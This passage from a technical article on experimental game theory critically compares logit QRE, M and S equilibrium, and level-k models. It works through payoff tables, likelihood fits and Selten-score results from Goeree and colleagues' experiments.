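Here too, (Y, Y) is the only Nash equilibrium and there are four M equilibria. The largest choice set covers about 15% of the triangle, and in it B is the most common choice, followed by R and then Y. No logit QRE lies in this set. The logit solutions form one path, which leaves the centre of the triangle on the side where Y is more common than R and ends at the Y corner. To reach the set, the path would have to cross the line where R and Y are equally common. Crossing it would require R and Y to have equal payoffs under the logit rule, but everywhere on that line Y earns more than R, by exactly the share of people who choose B.

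Goeree and Louis report that 62% of choices were in this region. A single choice is always a corner of the triangle, so the figure presumably counts choices from the clusters whose averages lie inside the region. This result is the paper's clearest evidence against logit QRE, because the experimenters designed the game around a region that the model excludes for every value of λ. Most of the remaining choices appear to belong to the second-largest set, in which B is followed by Y.

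The last game comes from Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| **B** | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| **Y** | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The game has six pure Nash equilibria, which form a circle when joined by the mixed equilibria between neighbours. The economist Andrew McLennan had predicted that people would not settle into repeating any one of them. M equilibrium has a single symmetric choice set, in which R is the most common choice, followed by Y and then B. Nearly all the data fell in this set, with average choices close to the R corner.

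Goeree and Louis are too generous in considering this a win over classical game theory. R is never worse than B or Y and is sometimes better than each, so Selten's perfect equilibrium already selects (R, R). The logit QRE path leads to the same corner. The game is good evidence against McLennan's prediction but does little to show which of the other theories is right.

### Fitting one parameter to four games

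Goeree and Louis fitted logit QRE and mu equilibrium by maximum likelihood to the 1,680 choices from the four three-strategy games. In the table, a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, and the random-choice column is based on a probability of one third for every strategy.

| Game | Choices | Random choice | Logit QRE | Mu equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 480 | −527.3 | −470.0 | −429.8 |
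| DS2 | 480 | −527.3 | −527.3 | −449.8 |
| No logit | 480 | −527.3 | −496.2 | −468.3 |
| Kohlberg–Mertens | 240 | −263.7 | −183.3 | −175.3 |
| All four, one parameter | 1,680 | −1845.7 | −1784.3 | −1529.9 |

In DS2 the best logit QRE could do was λ = 0, or pure randomness. With a single parameter for all four games, it improves on random choice by 61 points and mu equilibrium improves on it by 316. (The separate results that Goeree and Louis report for mu equilibrium at the pooled estimate add up to −1538.2, not −1529.9. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

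They then used the parameter estimated from each game to predict each of the others, for twelve predictions in total. Logit QRE beat random choice in four, tied in three and did worse in five. Mu equilibrium beat it in eleven.

These comparisons gave mu equilibrium more flexibility than logit QRE, however. When a game had several mu equilibria, Goeree and Louis matched each participant to the one closest to that person's choices, but they used a single logit QRE prediction for everyone. At the pooled estimate of ε = 0.384, their formulas give five mu equilibria in each DS game and three in the no-logit game.

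The matching also affects the out-of-sample test. The ε estimated from DS2 fits DS1 almost as well as DS1's own estimate, with a log-likelihood of −429.9 against −429.8. This is possible only if people were matched to equilibria again using their DS1 choices. Only ε is therefore out of sample, because each person's equilibrium comes from the data the model is supposed to predict.

Two results show how mu equilibrium performs when everyone must play the same equilibrium. The Kohlberg–Mertens game has only one mu equilibrium, and it beats logit QRE by just 8 points. The DS games also have only one when ε is set to 0.522, the estimate from the no-logit game. It scores −468.5 in DS1, about the same as the best-fitting logit QRE, and −640.0 in DS2, far worse than random choice. Most of mu equilibrium's advantage seems to come from letting people play different equilibria, and little from the ranking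 rule itself.

Mu equilibrium would still fit better than logit QRE if the model assigned each participant an equal probability of playing each available equilibrium, instead of picking the closest one. This change would lower the log-likelihood by at most ln 5, or 1.6, per person in each DS game and ln 3, or 1.1, in the no-logit game. With 32 people in each of these games, the total loss is at most 138 points. Mu equilibrium would then score about −1668 or better, compared with −1784 for logit QRE.

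People clearly differed from one another in ways that a single logit QRE can't describe. This may not require several equilibria, since a logit QRE with a different λ for each person would also allow people to differ. In the matching-pennies experiments in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) reject QRE for the pooled data, but when they test participants individually, they can't reject it for more than half of them. This gives some reason to try a logit QRE with individual λ values.

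### Sets that are too small or too large

M equilibrium requires beliefs to rank all of a player's options correctly, including the ones the player would hardly consider. Goeree and García-Pola built a symmetric game to show how restrictive this can be:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| **B** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Y** | 20 | 40 | 100 |

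R pays more than B if Y is more common than B, B pays more than Y if R is more common than Y, and R pays more than Y if R is more common than B. No ranking of the strategies by frequency matches the payoff ranking it produces. The only M equilibrium has everyone choosing each strategy one third of the time and believing that others do the same. Participants chose Y 48% of the time, B 38% and R 14%. Y was the best reply to their average belief, so choosing it most often made sense, but they chose B more often than R even though R paid more.

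The opposite problem, that the prediction can be too permissive, is more serious. Suppose strategy A pays 10 dollars and B pays nothing, whatever the other player does. Nearly everyone will choose A, but M equilibrium predicts only that at least half will, so it would allow 49% to choose B. The choice set is this large because it contains every regular QRE, including the logit QRE with λ = 0, in which players ignore payoffs.

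Goeree and Louis regard M equilibrium as a baseline to which researchers can add further restrictions. A large set is acceptable for that purpose, but it lowers M equilibrium's score as a prediction. If everyone takes the 10 dollars, M equilibrium has a perfect hit rate but an area of one half, so it scores only 0.5 on Selten's measure. A theory that predicted that at least 95% of choices would be A would score 0.95. M equilibrium has no parameter that would let a researcher require fewer mistakes when the better choice is this obvious, which is why Goeree and García-Pola gave S equilibrium a tolerance.

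## How does S equilibrium let the size of the prediction vary?

S equilibrium has a tolerance, ε, that limits how often players may choose an inferior strategy. In the game where A always pays 10 dollars and B pays nothing, setting ε = 1/19 means that players choose B less than one nineteenth as often as A. They therefore choose A more than 95% of the time, compared with more than 50% under M equilibrium. A researcher who expects more mistakes can raise ε, which makes the predicted set larger.

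### Only the best option matters

A strategy is inferior if some other strategy has a higher expected payoff. In an S equilibrium, players choose every inferior strategy less than ε times as often as their most frequent strategy. Their beliefs about the other players' choices may be wrong, but the strategy that is best under those beliefs must also be best against the actual choices.

In symbols, let mᵢ be the probability of player i's most frequent strategy. Let Uᵢ be the highest expected payoff player i can get, given either a belief ωᵢ or the others' actual choices x₋ᵢ. The condition on choices is

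uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) < Uᵢ(x₋ᵢ) implies xᵢ(a) < ε · mᵢ,

and the condition on beliefs is

uᵢ(a, ωᵢ) < Uᵢ(ωᵢ) if and only if uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) < Uᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

Both conditions must hold for every player i and every strategy a, with ε between 0 and 1. As in M equilibrium, the prediction consists of a choice set and a belief set that are consistent with each other, neither of which can be enlarged, together with their boundaries.

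Since ε is below 1, the most frequent strategy can't be less than ε times as common as itself, so it can't be inferior. The conditions don't restrict how often players choose the inferior strategies relative to one another. If R is best, players may choose B more or less often than Y, whatever B and Y earn.

Existence is easy to prove because every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions for any ε. In a Nash equilibrium, players never use an inferior strategy and their beliefs are correct. Raising ε only loosens the condition on choices, so each choice set at a low ε lies inside a choice set at a higher ε.

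Goeree and García-Pola could have limited the probability of an inferior strategy directly, as Selten did, by requiring it to be below ε/K for a player with K strategies. The two versions nearly coincide when ε is small but differ when it is large. Suppose players have three strategies, R is the best, and they choose R 60% of the time and B 40%. The relative limit allows this once ε exceeds 2/3, but the direct limit never does because 40% is more than a third.

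### Why M equilibrium allows only one point in g3

When a player has two strategies, the best one determines the whole ranking, and S equilibrium with ε close to 1 gives the same choice sets as M equilibrium. With three strategies, the two theories can differ sharply. Goeree and García-Pola's game g3, in which M equilibrium predicts only uniform play, shows why.

Each strategy in g3 is a best reply to two of the opponent's three strategies and earns 20 less than the best reply against the third. R earns less against B, B against Y, and Y against R. A player should therefore pick R if B is rarest, B if Y is rarest, and Y if R is rarest.

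Suppose R is the most common choice, followed by Y and then B. R is the best strategy because its bad match, B, is the rarest choice. B is second best because its bad match, Y, is less common than Y's bad match, R. The payoff ranking is therefore R, B, Y, which differs from the frequency ranking, so M equilibrium rules out this frequency ranking. It rules out Y, B, R and B, R, Y for the same reason. It also rules out the other three rankings, because the most common strategy in each isn't the best one. For instance, if the frequency ranking is R, B, Y, then Y is rarest and B is the best strategy.

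M equilibrium and regular QRE therefore allow only the centre of the triangle. S equilibrium doesn't depend on which action ranks second, so three of the six rankings satisfy it. Each of these rankings gives a choice set that covers a twelfth of the triangle at ε = 1/2 and approaches a sixth as ε approaches 1. The belief sets are larger because Y is the best reply to any belief in which R is the opponent's least likely choice, and such beliefs fill a third of the triangle.

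The average choices had one of the accepted rankings, Y–B–R, but participants chose B so often that the set includes those averages only if ε exceeds about 0.79.

Goeree and Louis pointed out that ranking all options keeps information that is lost when a player only picks the best one. S equilibrium leaves out that information by design.

### Two examples by hand

In the chain-store game, fighting is inferior for the Incumbent unless the Entrant is certain to stay out. If f is the probability of fighting, the tolerance requires f < ε(1 − f), or f < ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 1/3, f must be below 1/4. Entering is best for the Entrant whenever f is below 1/3, so staying out must also have a probability below 1/4. The choice set is a square with sides of 1/4 and an area of 1/16. The Incumbent may believe anything about the Entrant, but the Entrant must believe that f is below 1/3.

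With ε = 2/3, the limit on how often the Incumbent fights rises to 2/5, above the Entrant's threshold of 1/3. The set in which the Entrant mostly enters grows to 2/15 of the square, or 13%. A second set appears, in which the Incumbent fights between 1/3 and 2/5 of the time and the Entrant mostly stays out. It covers 2/75 of the square, or 2.7%. The sizes of the belief sets are reversed, with two thirds of beliefs supporting staying out and one third supporting entry.

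The second set exists only when ε is above 1/2. Selten's case against the threat to fight therefore holds in S equilibrium as long as the Incumbent doesn't fight by mistake too often. If it fights more than a third of the time, for whatever reason, staying out is the sensible reply.

In the running game, let p be the share of A in symmetric play. When p is below 2/3, A is best. B must then be less than ε times as common as A, so p must be above 1/(1 + ε). When p is above 2/3, B is best but A is more common, which no ε allows. The predicted range therefore runs from 1/(1 + ε) to 2/3.

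| ε | Predicted share of A | Part of the line |
|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.63 to 0.67 | 4% |
| 0.5 or less | exactly 2/3 | 0% |

The range has a positive length only if 1/(1 + ε) is below 2/3, that is, if ε is above 1/2. At lower values, only the mixed Nash equilibrium remains. A strict tolerance makes little sense in this game because B has to be half as common as A even when nobody makes a mistake.

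### How large a choice set can be

A player's choice set is largest when one strategy is best whatever the others do. It then contains every mixture in which each of the other strategies is less than ε times as common as the best one. For a player with K strategies, Goeree and García-Pola calculate its share of the choice simplex as the product of

kε / (1 + kε)

for k from 1 to K − 1. With three strategies and ε = 1/6, the two factors are 1/7 and 1/4, and their product is 1/28.

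Geometry gives the same answer. If R is best, B and Y must each be less than a sixth as common as R. In shares of R, B and Y, this region is a kite with corners at (1, 0, 0), (6/7, 1/7, 0), (3/4, 1/8, 1/8) and (6/7, 0, 1/7). The line from the R corner to the opposite corner cuts the kite into two triangles, each covering 1/56 of the simplex.

| Strategies | ε = 1/6 | ε = 1/2 | ε close to 1 | M equilibrium |
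|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 10% | 25% | 4.2% |

With three strategies and a small tolerance ε, halving ε cuts the maximum size of the prediction to roughly a quarter. But this maximum exceeds M equilibrium's once ε passes 1/2 with three strategies, or about 0.3 with four, so S equilibrium isn't always the more precise theory.

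In almost every game, the largest share of the game's choice space that one choice set can fill is the product of the players' individual limits. All the sets together can't fill more than the smallest individual limit. For two players with three strategies each and ε = 1/6, each player's limit is 1/28, so one set can fill at most 1/784 of the space and all the sets together at most 1/28.

The sets can again cover more of the symmetric triangle than the theorem suggests. In g3, three sets together approach half of it. The tolerance ε limits this coverage. In the matching game where M equilibrium's six sets fill the triangle, S equilibrium with ε = 1/6 has one set at each corner, and the three cover 3/28 of the triangle, or about 11%. An average near the centre would contradict S equilibrium at that tolerance.

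### Robust and colourable sets

Some S equilibria are points or lines. In the chain-store game, any Nash equilibrium in which the Entrant is certain to stay out is an S equilibrium at every ε, and these equilibria form a line along one side of the square. When ε is at least 1/2, there is another line, where the Incumbent fights exactly a third of the time and the Entrant is indifferent, so it may enter with any probability. Goeree and García-Pola regard such sets as irrelevant to real behaviour. They call an S equilibrium robust if no other S equilibrium at the same ε has a choice set of higher dimension. In the chain-store game, only the full-dimensional sets are robust.

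This requirement comes from an objection to perfect equilibrium, which has to survive only one sequence of mistakes. In one of the paper's three-player games, choosing B a third of the time and Y two thirds of the time is a perfect equilibrium, but the beliefs that support it lie on a curve in the triangle. Random mistakes would almost certainly move beliefs off that curve, and the mixture would no longer be a best reply.

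Robustness compares sets within a game, so a single point can be robust if the game has no larger set. In matching pennies, for example, uniform play is robust because it is the only S equilibrium. In the running game with ε at or below 1/2, the mixed equilibrium is robust only if asymmetric play is excluded. Otherwise it is ruled out by the full-sized sets around (A, B) and (B, A), even though participants without fixed roles cannot reach those sets.

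A set is colourable if it can take the colour of its most frequent strategy, as the red, blue and yellow regions in the triangles do. A set is always colourable when one strategy is strictly best throughout it. If the best strategy has an exact copy, players may divide their choices between the two in any way, so the set can be full-sized but not colourable.

Goeree and García-Pola write that colourability makes tied strategies equally likely, but their formula requires only that each be at least ε times as common as the most frequent one. At ε = 0.4, the mixed equilibrium of the running game is colourable under the formula but not under their description. This discrepancy does not affect the robust, full-sized sets.

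They also prove that almost every game has a full-sized, robust and colourable set for some ε. When everyone chooses uniformly, each player normally has one strictly best strategy, and it stays best if choices shift slightly. Players can then use that strategy a little more than the others, which is enough if ε is close to 1. The proof doesn't show that such a set exists for a small ε.

### Testing a point instead of solving an equation

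Finding a QRE means solving for a fixed point. Goeree and García-Pola avoid this with a function they call the S potential. Call a strategy frequent if its probability is at least ε times that of the player's most common strategy. The potential is

Σᵢ [lowest payoff among player i's frequent strategies − Uᵢ(x₋ᵢ)].

Each term is zero if all of that player's frequent strategies are best replies, and negative otherwise. The sum is therefore zero on the choice sets and negative elsewhere, apart from some boundary points. Here are three values for symmetric play in the running game with ε = 0.8:

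| Chance of A | Frequent strategies | A's payoff | B's payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | A and B | 0.96 | 0.52 | −0.88 |
| 0.60 | A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.70 | A | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

At 0.52, players choose B too often, given that it earns less than A. At 0.70, they mostly choose A although B earns more. Only 0.60 passes the test. The test takes a few subtractions, and a researcher can apply it to any point without knowing where the equilibria are.

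Expected payoffs are polynomials in the choice probabilities, so a finite number of polynomial inequalities describes each choice set. The whole region is easy to draw in a triangle, but games with many players or strategies have far more points to test. The potential is little help in guiding a search because it jumps; in the example, it goes from about −0.67 to 0 as the probability of A passes 5/9.

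The name "S potential" can be misleading because game theorists already used "potential" for a different function. In the potential games that van Damme describes, a single function of the pure strategies rises whenever a player gains by switching. Only some games have such a function. In the running game, it is highest at (A, B) and (B, A). Every game has an S potential, which in the running game reaches its maximum of zero at all three Nash equilibria.

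### Selten's mistakes without Myerson's ranking

Selten originally defined perfect equilibrium through perturbed games, in which players can't push the probability of any strategy below some minimum. van Damme explains the minimum as the result of "momentary insanity". Selten shrinks these minimums to zero, whereas Goeree and García-Pola let them stay large, as long as the strategy a player intends to use is still the most frequent, and call a Nash equilibrium of such a game ε-perfect. (This is not the same as the ε-perfect inequality given earlier, which caps the probability of an inferior strategy at ε.)

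They prove that the S choice sets for all values of ε together contain exactly these ε-perfect equilibria. Suppose R is the best reply and a player chooses R, B and Y 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the minimums are 10%, 30% and 10%, the player has 50% left to allocate. Putting all of it on R is the best reply the minimums allow, and it gives 60%, 30% and 10%. S equilibrium therefore allows no new choices, but it adds a limit on how large the mistakes may be and a set of beliefs for each set of choices.

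M equilibrium corresponds in the same way to Myerson's ε-proper equilibria, so M and S equilibrium differ much as proper and perfect equilibrium do. In the game where (Y, Y) is the only proper equilibrium, M equilibrium excludes (B, B), but S equilibrium has a set next to it. In that set, B is the most common choice, followed by R and then Y, which is the pattern of mistakes Myerson objected to. With ε = 1/6, the set covers 1/56 of the triangle, half as much as the set around Y, which covers 1/28.

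Every regular QRE also belongs to some S choice set, because monotonicity makes the best strategy the most frequent. If choices lie outside the S sets for every ε, no regular QRE can fit them. Some choices inside an S set fit no regular QRE, as g3 shows. A particular ε can exclude a QRE that is too noisy. In the logit QRE of the running game with λ = 1, B is about three quarters as common as A, so S equilibrium includes this QRE only if ε is above roughly 0.75.

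### Does epsilon measure complexity?

Goeree and García-Pola call ε a complexity parameter. They expect it to be larger in games where the best reply is harder to identify, and they designed g3 so that two strategies tie for best against any choice the opponent makes. It seems reasonable that people make more mistakes in such a game, but the theory gives no way to calculate ε from the payoffs. Researchers have to estimate it from the choices that the theory is supposed to explain. Goeree and García-Pola use two estimation methods, which give 0.07 and 1.00 for g3, and they interpret only the 1.00 as a sign of complexity.

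A high ε can also have causes unrelated to complexity. Suppose that everyone understands the running game perfectly and 65% of choices are A. A then earns 0.70 and B earns 0.65, so people who choose B give up only 0.05. Yet S equilibrium includes this outcome only if ε is above 0.54. The definition ignores the size of payoff differences. If A always paid one cent more than B, many people might not bother to choose A, and the estimated ε would be high even though the game is easy.

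Complexity can be measured from the payoffs, at least for two-strategy games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 such games from people who got no feedback between games. They scored each model's completeness on a scale from random prediction (0%) to an unrestricted neural network, which they treated as the best possible prediction (100%). Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A level-1 model with risk aversion and the same noise in every game scored 82%. A two-step model scored 96% when neural networks set both the players' noise and the noise they expected from others for each game.

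Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from features of the payoff tables that predict this noise. The features include the number of reasoning steps needed to reach equilibrium, how difficult the trade-offs between strategies are, and how unequal the two players' payoffs are. In a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games, people took longer over games with higher index scores and were less sure of their choices. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in each measure. Payoff inequality may also affect choices by changing what people want rather than how hard they find the game.

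These results support the sensible part of the complexity interpretation, that mistakes depend on the game. But we can't simply use them to set ε for three-strategy games played over fifteen rounds with feedback. Without a rule for setting ε in such games, it is safer to read it as a fitted tolerance.

A researcher who fits ε separately to each game also recreates the hidden region that Goeree and García-Pola object to in QRE. Selten's measure subtracts the area that S equilibrium predicts at the chosen ε, but not the area it predicts at other values the researcher could have chosen. In g3, the predictions at those values together cover half of the triangle, while regular QRE allows a single point. Fixing ε before the session, or taking it from other games, would remove this advantage.

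## Which theory predicted choices best in the thirteen-game experiment?

S equilibrium predicted choices better than regular QRE, logit QRE and level-k in every overall comparison Goeree and García-Pola made. How strongly this result favors S equilibrium depends on which games they chose and how they scored each theory.

The experiment had 141 participants, who made 2,163 choices over 16 sessions, six in a laboratory and ten online over Zoom. All thirteen games were symmetric and gave each player three strategies. G1, G2 and G3 had three players, and g1 to g10 had two. Each game lasted fifteen rounds, except g4, g5 and g6, which lasted seven. Six of the games had only eight participants, and none had more than 18.

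### A game with a tie for the best reply

In g2, the three-strategy game described earlier, participants chose B 88% of the time, although B can't be the most common choice in any regular QRE. B always earns more than R, so players in a regular QRE choose B more often than R. Y then earns more than R too, so they also choose Y more often than R, which makes Y earn more than B. Y must therefore be the most common choice, followed by B and then R. None of the sixteen participants had choice frequencies in the sixth of the triangle with this ranking.

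However, the proof depends on an exact tie. B and Y earn the same whenever R and Y are equally common, so a line of equal payoffs coincides with a line of equal frequencies. Goeree and Louis treat games with this property as special cases, because a slight change in the payoffs can change which outcomes the theory allows. If B paid 101 tokens against B instead of 100 (less than one Australian cent more), then with 88% of choices on B, 7% on Y and 5% on R, B would earn 95.3, Y 94.8 and R 76.1. The payoff ranking would then match the frequency ranking, so some regular QRE would predict these choices.

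That QRE would need a strange response rule. Players would choose B more than twelve times as often as Y because of a half-token difference in earnings, but would choose Y only slightly more often than R even though Y earns almost 19 tokens more. So g2 is still evidence against QRE with any sensible response rule, even though the strict impossibility is fragile.

The evidence against level-k is much weaker, because the result in g2 depends on how level-1 players break a tie and is little evidence about whether people reason in steps. A level-1 player expects an opponent to play each strategy a third of the time, which makes B and Y tie at 73.3 tokens. Goeree and García-Pola give level-k a region covering one sixth of the triangle. That size fits the assumption that level-1 players split evenly between B and Y, in which case all higher levels choose Y. With the extra token for B, every level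 from 1 upwards would choose B. If 18% of people were at level 0, level-k would predict 6% R, 88% B and 6% Y, which exactly matches the observed choices.

Game g3 has even more ties. All three strategies earn the same against a random opponent, so level-k, like regular QRE, predicts exactly equal shares. Neither theory matched the data, and one of the two session averages also fell outside all of S equilibrium's choice sets. Mistakes cost players little money in this game. Against the average choices, Y earned 66.0 tokens, R 61.2 and B 59.2. Choosing B instead of Y cost less than five cents, and only in rounds that paid for the choice.

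### Identical and nearly identical strategies

R and B are clones in g7, meaning that choosing R pays the same as choosing B, whatever the other player does. In any regular QRE, players choose R and B equally often, and each less often than Y. But participants chose R 65%, B 29% and Y 6% of the time.

The clones, R and B, affect the other player differently, so the value of Y depends on how often people choose each one. Y is the best choice when R and B are equally common, but it wasn't at the uneven split that participants reached. The payoffs give an individual no reason to prefer R to B, so nobody gains by switching clones to correct an uneven split. R may have been popular only because of its place on the screen.

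The assumption that players use tied strategies equally often fails here. Goeree and García-Pola also tested a one-parameter model called ε-proper, which fits g7 almost perfectly. It uses the same rule as mu equilibrium, so players can divide their choices between tied strategies in any proportion.

Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, connect logit's wider problem with clones to the usual assumption that payoff noise is independent across strategies. Their model instead assumes that players don't know how the noise terms are related and take an optimistic view. In simulations, it reproduces clone effects that standard logit models can't.

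In g8, R and Y are only nearly clones, and R is weakly dominated. Logit QRE predicts that players will choose them almost equally often, but participants chose Y 76% of the time and R 18%. Goeree and García-Pola write that the choices refute QRE's predictions in both clone games, but in g8 they refute only the logit version. The region of regular QRE contained seven of the eight participants, one more than S equilibrium did.

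### Pairs of games that level-k treats alike

Level-k predicts that people will play two games alike if the chain of best replies is the same in both, and two pairs of games test this. In the first pair, G2 and G3, level-1 players choose Y and players at all higher levels choose B. Participants chose R 20% of the time, B 50% and Y 30% in G2, and R 7%, B 66% and Y 27% in G3.

These results are less damaging to level-k than one might expect from a test designed to challenge it. If the researcher may choose any distribution of levels, level-k allows a third of the triangle in each game. This region contained 14 of the 18 participants in G2 and 17 of 18 in G3, more than the region allowed by either rival theory. But the average choices in the two games require different distributions. Only level-0 players choose R, and they do so a third of the time, so level 0 would have to make up 60% of the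 players in G2 and 21% in G3. Most level-k studies find far fewer level-0 players than either figure.

The other pair of games, g9 and g10, is far stronger evidence against the level-k model. Every level above 0 chooses R in both games, so the predicted share of B can't exceed one third, even if everyone is at level 0. Participants chose R 58% of the time in g9, but in g10 they chose B 89% of the time and R only 8%. No distribution of levels predicts anything close to the g10 result, and a tie can't explain the failure.

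S equilibrium's choice sets don't predict the difference between these two games either. They cover 20% and 9% of the triangle. Those are the areas of three complete corner regions, one for each strategy, at the tolerances Goeree and García-Pola chose. The sets therefore predict that people will concentrate on one strategy, but not which one. Goeree and García-Pola use the sizes of the belief sets to explain which strategy people choose.

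### Hit rates, areas and scores

For each game, Goeree and García-Pola calculated Selten's score, the hit rate minus the area, for all three theories. They allowed QRE any regular response rule and level-k any distribution of levels. For S equilibrium, they chose the tolerance ε that maximised its score in each game. The last row instead uses ε = 1/6 in all thirteen games.

| Game | Participants | R / B / Y chosen (%) | S | Regular QRE | Level-k |
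|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 9 | 90 / 6 / 4 | **0.85** | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| G2 | 18 | 20 / 50 / 30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | **0.44** |
| G3 | 18 | 7 / 66 / 27 | 0.52 | **0.67** | 0.61 |
| g1 | 8 | 7 / 71 / 22 | 0.13 | 0.09 | **0.17** |
| g2 | 16 | 6 / 88 / 6 | **0.70** | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| g3 | 16 | 14 / 38 / 48 | **0.17** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| g4 | 8 | 5 / 91 / 4 | **0.83** | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| g5 | 8 | 77 / 20 / 4 | **0.69** | 0.67 | 0.54 |
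| g6 | 8 | 2 / 7 / 91 | **0.84** | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| g7 | 8 | 65 / 29 / 6 | **0.44** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| g8 | 8 | 18 / 7 / 76 | **0.72** | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| g9 | 16 | 58 / 15 / 27 | **0.42** | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| g10 | 16 | 8 / 89 / 3 | **0.78** | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| All, one ε | | | **0.52** | 0.38 | 0.30 |

With one ε for all games, S equilibrium was about as accurate as regular QRE, and its predicted region was about a quarter of the size. Its hit rate was 0.58 and its area was 0.05, compared with 0.59 and 0.21 for regular QRE and 0.42 and 0.12 for level-k. S equilibrium did worse than regular QRE only in G3, and worse than level-k only in G2, G3 and g1.

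Goeree and García-Pola state that S equilibrium's pooled score is 44% higher than that of QRE, but its score of 0.52 is only 37% higher than QRE's 0.38. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the unrounded scores could differ by 40% at most. The 73% lead they report over level-k agrees with the table.

Choosing ε separately for each game gave S equilibrium an advantage over its rivals. Its region shrinks towards nothing as ε falls, so its best score can hardly be negative. This nearly guarantees the result, noted by Goeree and García-Pola, that S equilibrium always did better than a random prediction, unlike the other two theories. They also report that its lead over both rivals is statistically significant in a game-by-game comparison of scores (p = 0.004 and 0.003). The extra freedom isn't the main reason for the lead, because S equilibrium still averages 0.52 with one ε for all thirteen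 games, compared with 0.57 with a separate ε for each.

### Judging people one at a time

Every hit rate is a whole number of eighths, ninths, sixteenths or eighteenths, matching the number of participants in the game, so each participant seems to count as one observation. When the paper's abstract reports that small choice sets capture 58% of the data, the figure is a share of participants, averaged over games, not a share of choices.

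Placing one person's choice frequencies in the triangle is a questionable way to test theories of symmetric play. It checks whether that person's behaviour would make sense if everybody else behaved the same way, but the person was actually playing against a mixed group. Suppose that in the running game 60% of people always play A and 40% always play B. The average lies inside the ranges of both regular QRE and S equilibrium with ε = 0.8. But each person plays A with frequency 0 or 1, which is outside both ranges, so both theories would have a hit rate of zero.

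The method favours regions near the corners, because many people stick to one strategy. At ε = 1/6, S equilibrium's regions are mostly near the corners. Someone who plays fifteen rounds must choose the same strategy at least twelve times to fall inside a corner region.

A rule that doesn't use payoffs shows how much this matters. It predicts only that each person will stick to one strategy, no matter which, with the same tolerance of 1/6. Its region covers the three corners of the triangle, which make up 3/28 of the area, or 11%. It should correctly predict everyone whom S equilibrium does, except perhaps in g7, where S equilibrium also allows mixing between the two clones. Even with no hits in g7, the rule would have an average hit rate of at least 0.54 and a score of at least 0.43.

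A rule that ignores payoffs would therefore beat regular QRE and level-k. S equilibrium beats the rule by at most 0.09, so its use of payoffs can have added no more than that. The rule's tolerance was set with hindsight, since it comes from S equilibrium's estimate. Much of S equilibrium's success on this measure seems to come from people repeating their choices.

Exact ties in some games also increased S equilibrium's lead. Regular QRE and level-k correctly predicted no participant's choices in g2, g3 and g7. Over the other ten games, with ε still chosen for each game, S equilibrium averages 0.61 and regular QRE 0.51, so the gap falls from 0.20 to about 0.1. Most of the remaining gap comes from g9 and g10. Without them, the averages are 0.61 and 0.57. Regular QRE correctly predicted more participants' choices than S equilibrium in both games, but its region covered 67% and 58% of the triangle.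 This is a real weakness of regular QRE, which excludes too little when several strategies are best replies to themselves.

### Tests of fit

Goeree and García-Pola also compared observed choices with the predictions of one-parameter models, including logit QRE, level-k with a Poisson distribution of levels, ε-proper and ε-perfect. In the ε-perfect model, players choose each inferior strategy ε times as often as the best one, however bad it is. With ε = 0.1 and three strategies, they choose the best strategy 83% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time. For S equilibrium, Goeree and García-Pola used its whole choice set. For each model and game, they estimated the parameter by maximum likelihood and applied a G test at the 1% level.

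| Model | Games in which the test rejected it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium | none | 0 |
| ε-proper | g2, g3, g9, g10 | 4 |
| ε-perfect | G3, g2, g3, g9, g10 | 5 |
| Poisson level-k | G2, g1, g2, g3, g7, g9, g10 | 7 |
| Logit QRE | G2, G3, g2, g3, g5, g7, g8, g9, g10 | 9 |

S equilibrium has a G of 0.00, meaning a perfect match, in ten games. This is less impressive than it looks, because S equilibrium predicts a region, which has no single likelihood, so the calculation must use whichever point in the choice set fits the data best.

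The procedure enlarges the set until it just reaches the observed average, then scores the theory as if it had predicted that average. The estimates of ε confirm this. In g1, participants chose B 71% of the time and Y, the second most common choice, 22%. The ratio of Y to B is 0.31, which is also the estimated ε. The estimate also matches the corresponding ratio in G1 (0.07), g4 (0.06), g5 (0.26), g6 (0.08) and g8 (0.23).

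A larger ε only adds points to the choice sets, so it cannot make this fit worse. For almost any average in which the most common choice is the best reply, some ε gives a perfect fit. This is close to the practice that Goeree and García-Pola criticise in work on QRE and level-k. They define their region openly, but the test does not penalise a larger region.

This explains why the two estimates of ε for g3 differ so much. The estimate of 0.07 comes from the method that penalizes the theory for area, and at that value the choice sets cover about 1% of the triangle and contain the choices of three of the sixteen participants. The estimate of 1.00 comes from the method with no penalty for area, and at that value the sets cover half the triangle. The claim that S equilibrium is precise and the claim that the data do not reject it in any game therefore rest on different predictions. Across all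 thirteen games, the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates is about 0.1. If ε measured the complexity of a game, the two methods should agree at least roughly on which games are complex.

Goeree and García-Pola compare a region with single curves. A fairer test would also have used the best point in regular QRE's region. Regular QRE would still have failed in g2, g3 and g7, but its region contained more than 80% of participants in eight of the other ten games. Goeree and García-Pola's level-k players also make no mistakes above level 0, although Zhu and colleagues describe a version in which players at each level respond noisily to the level below.

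The fit test still shows that in all but one of the session averages, the most common choice was a best reply (possibly tied) to what people actually did. This wasn't guaranteed, since in g2 and g3 it is true of only half the points in the triangle.

### How many independent observations?

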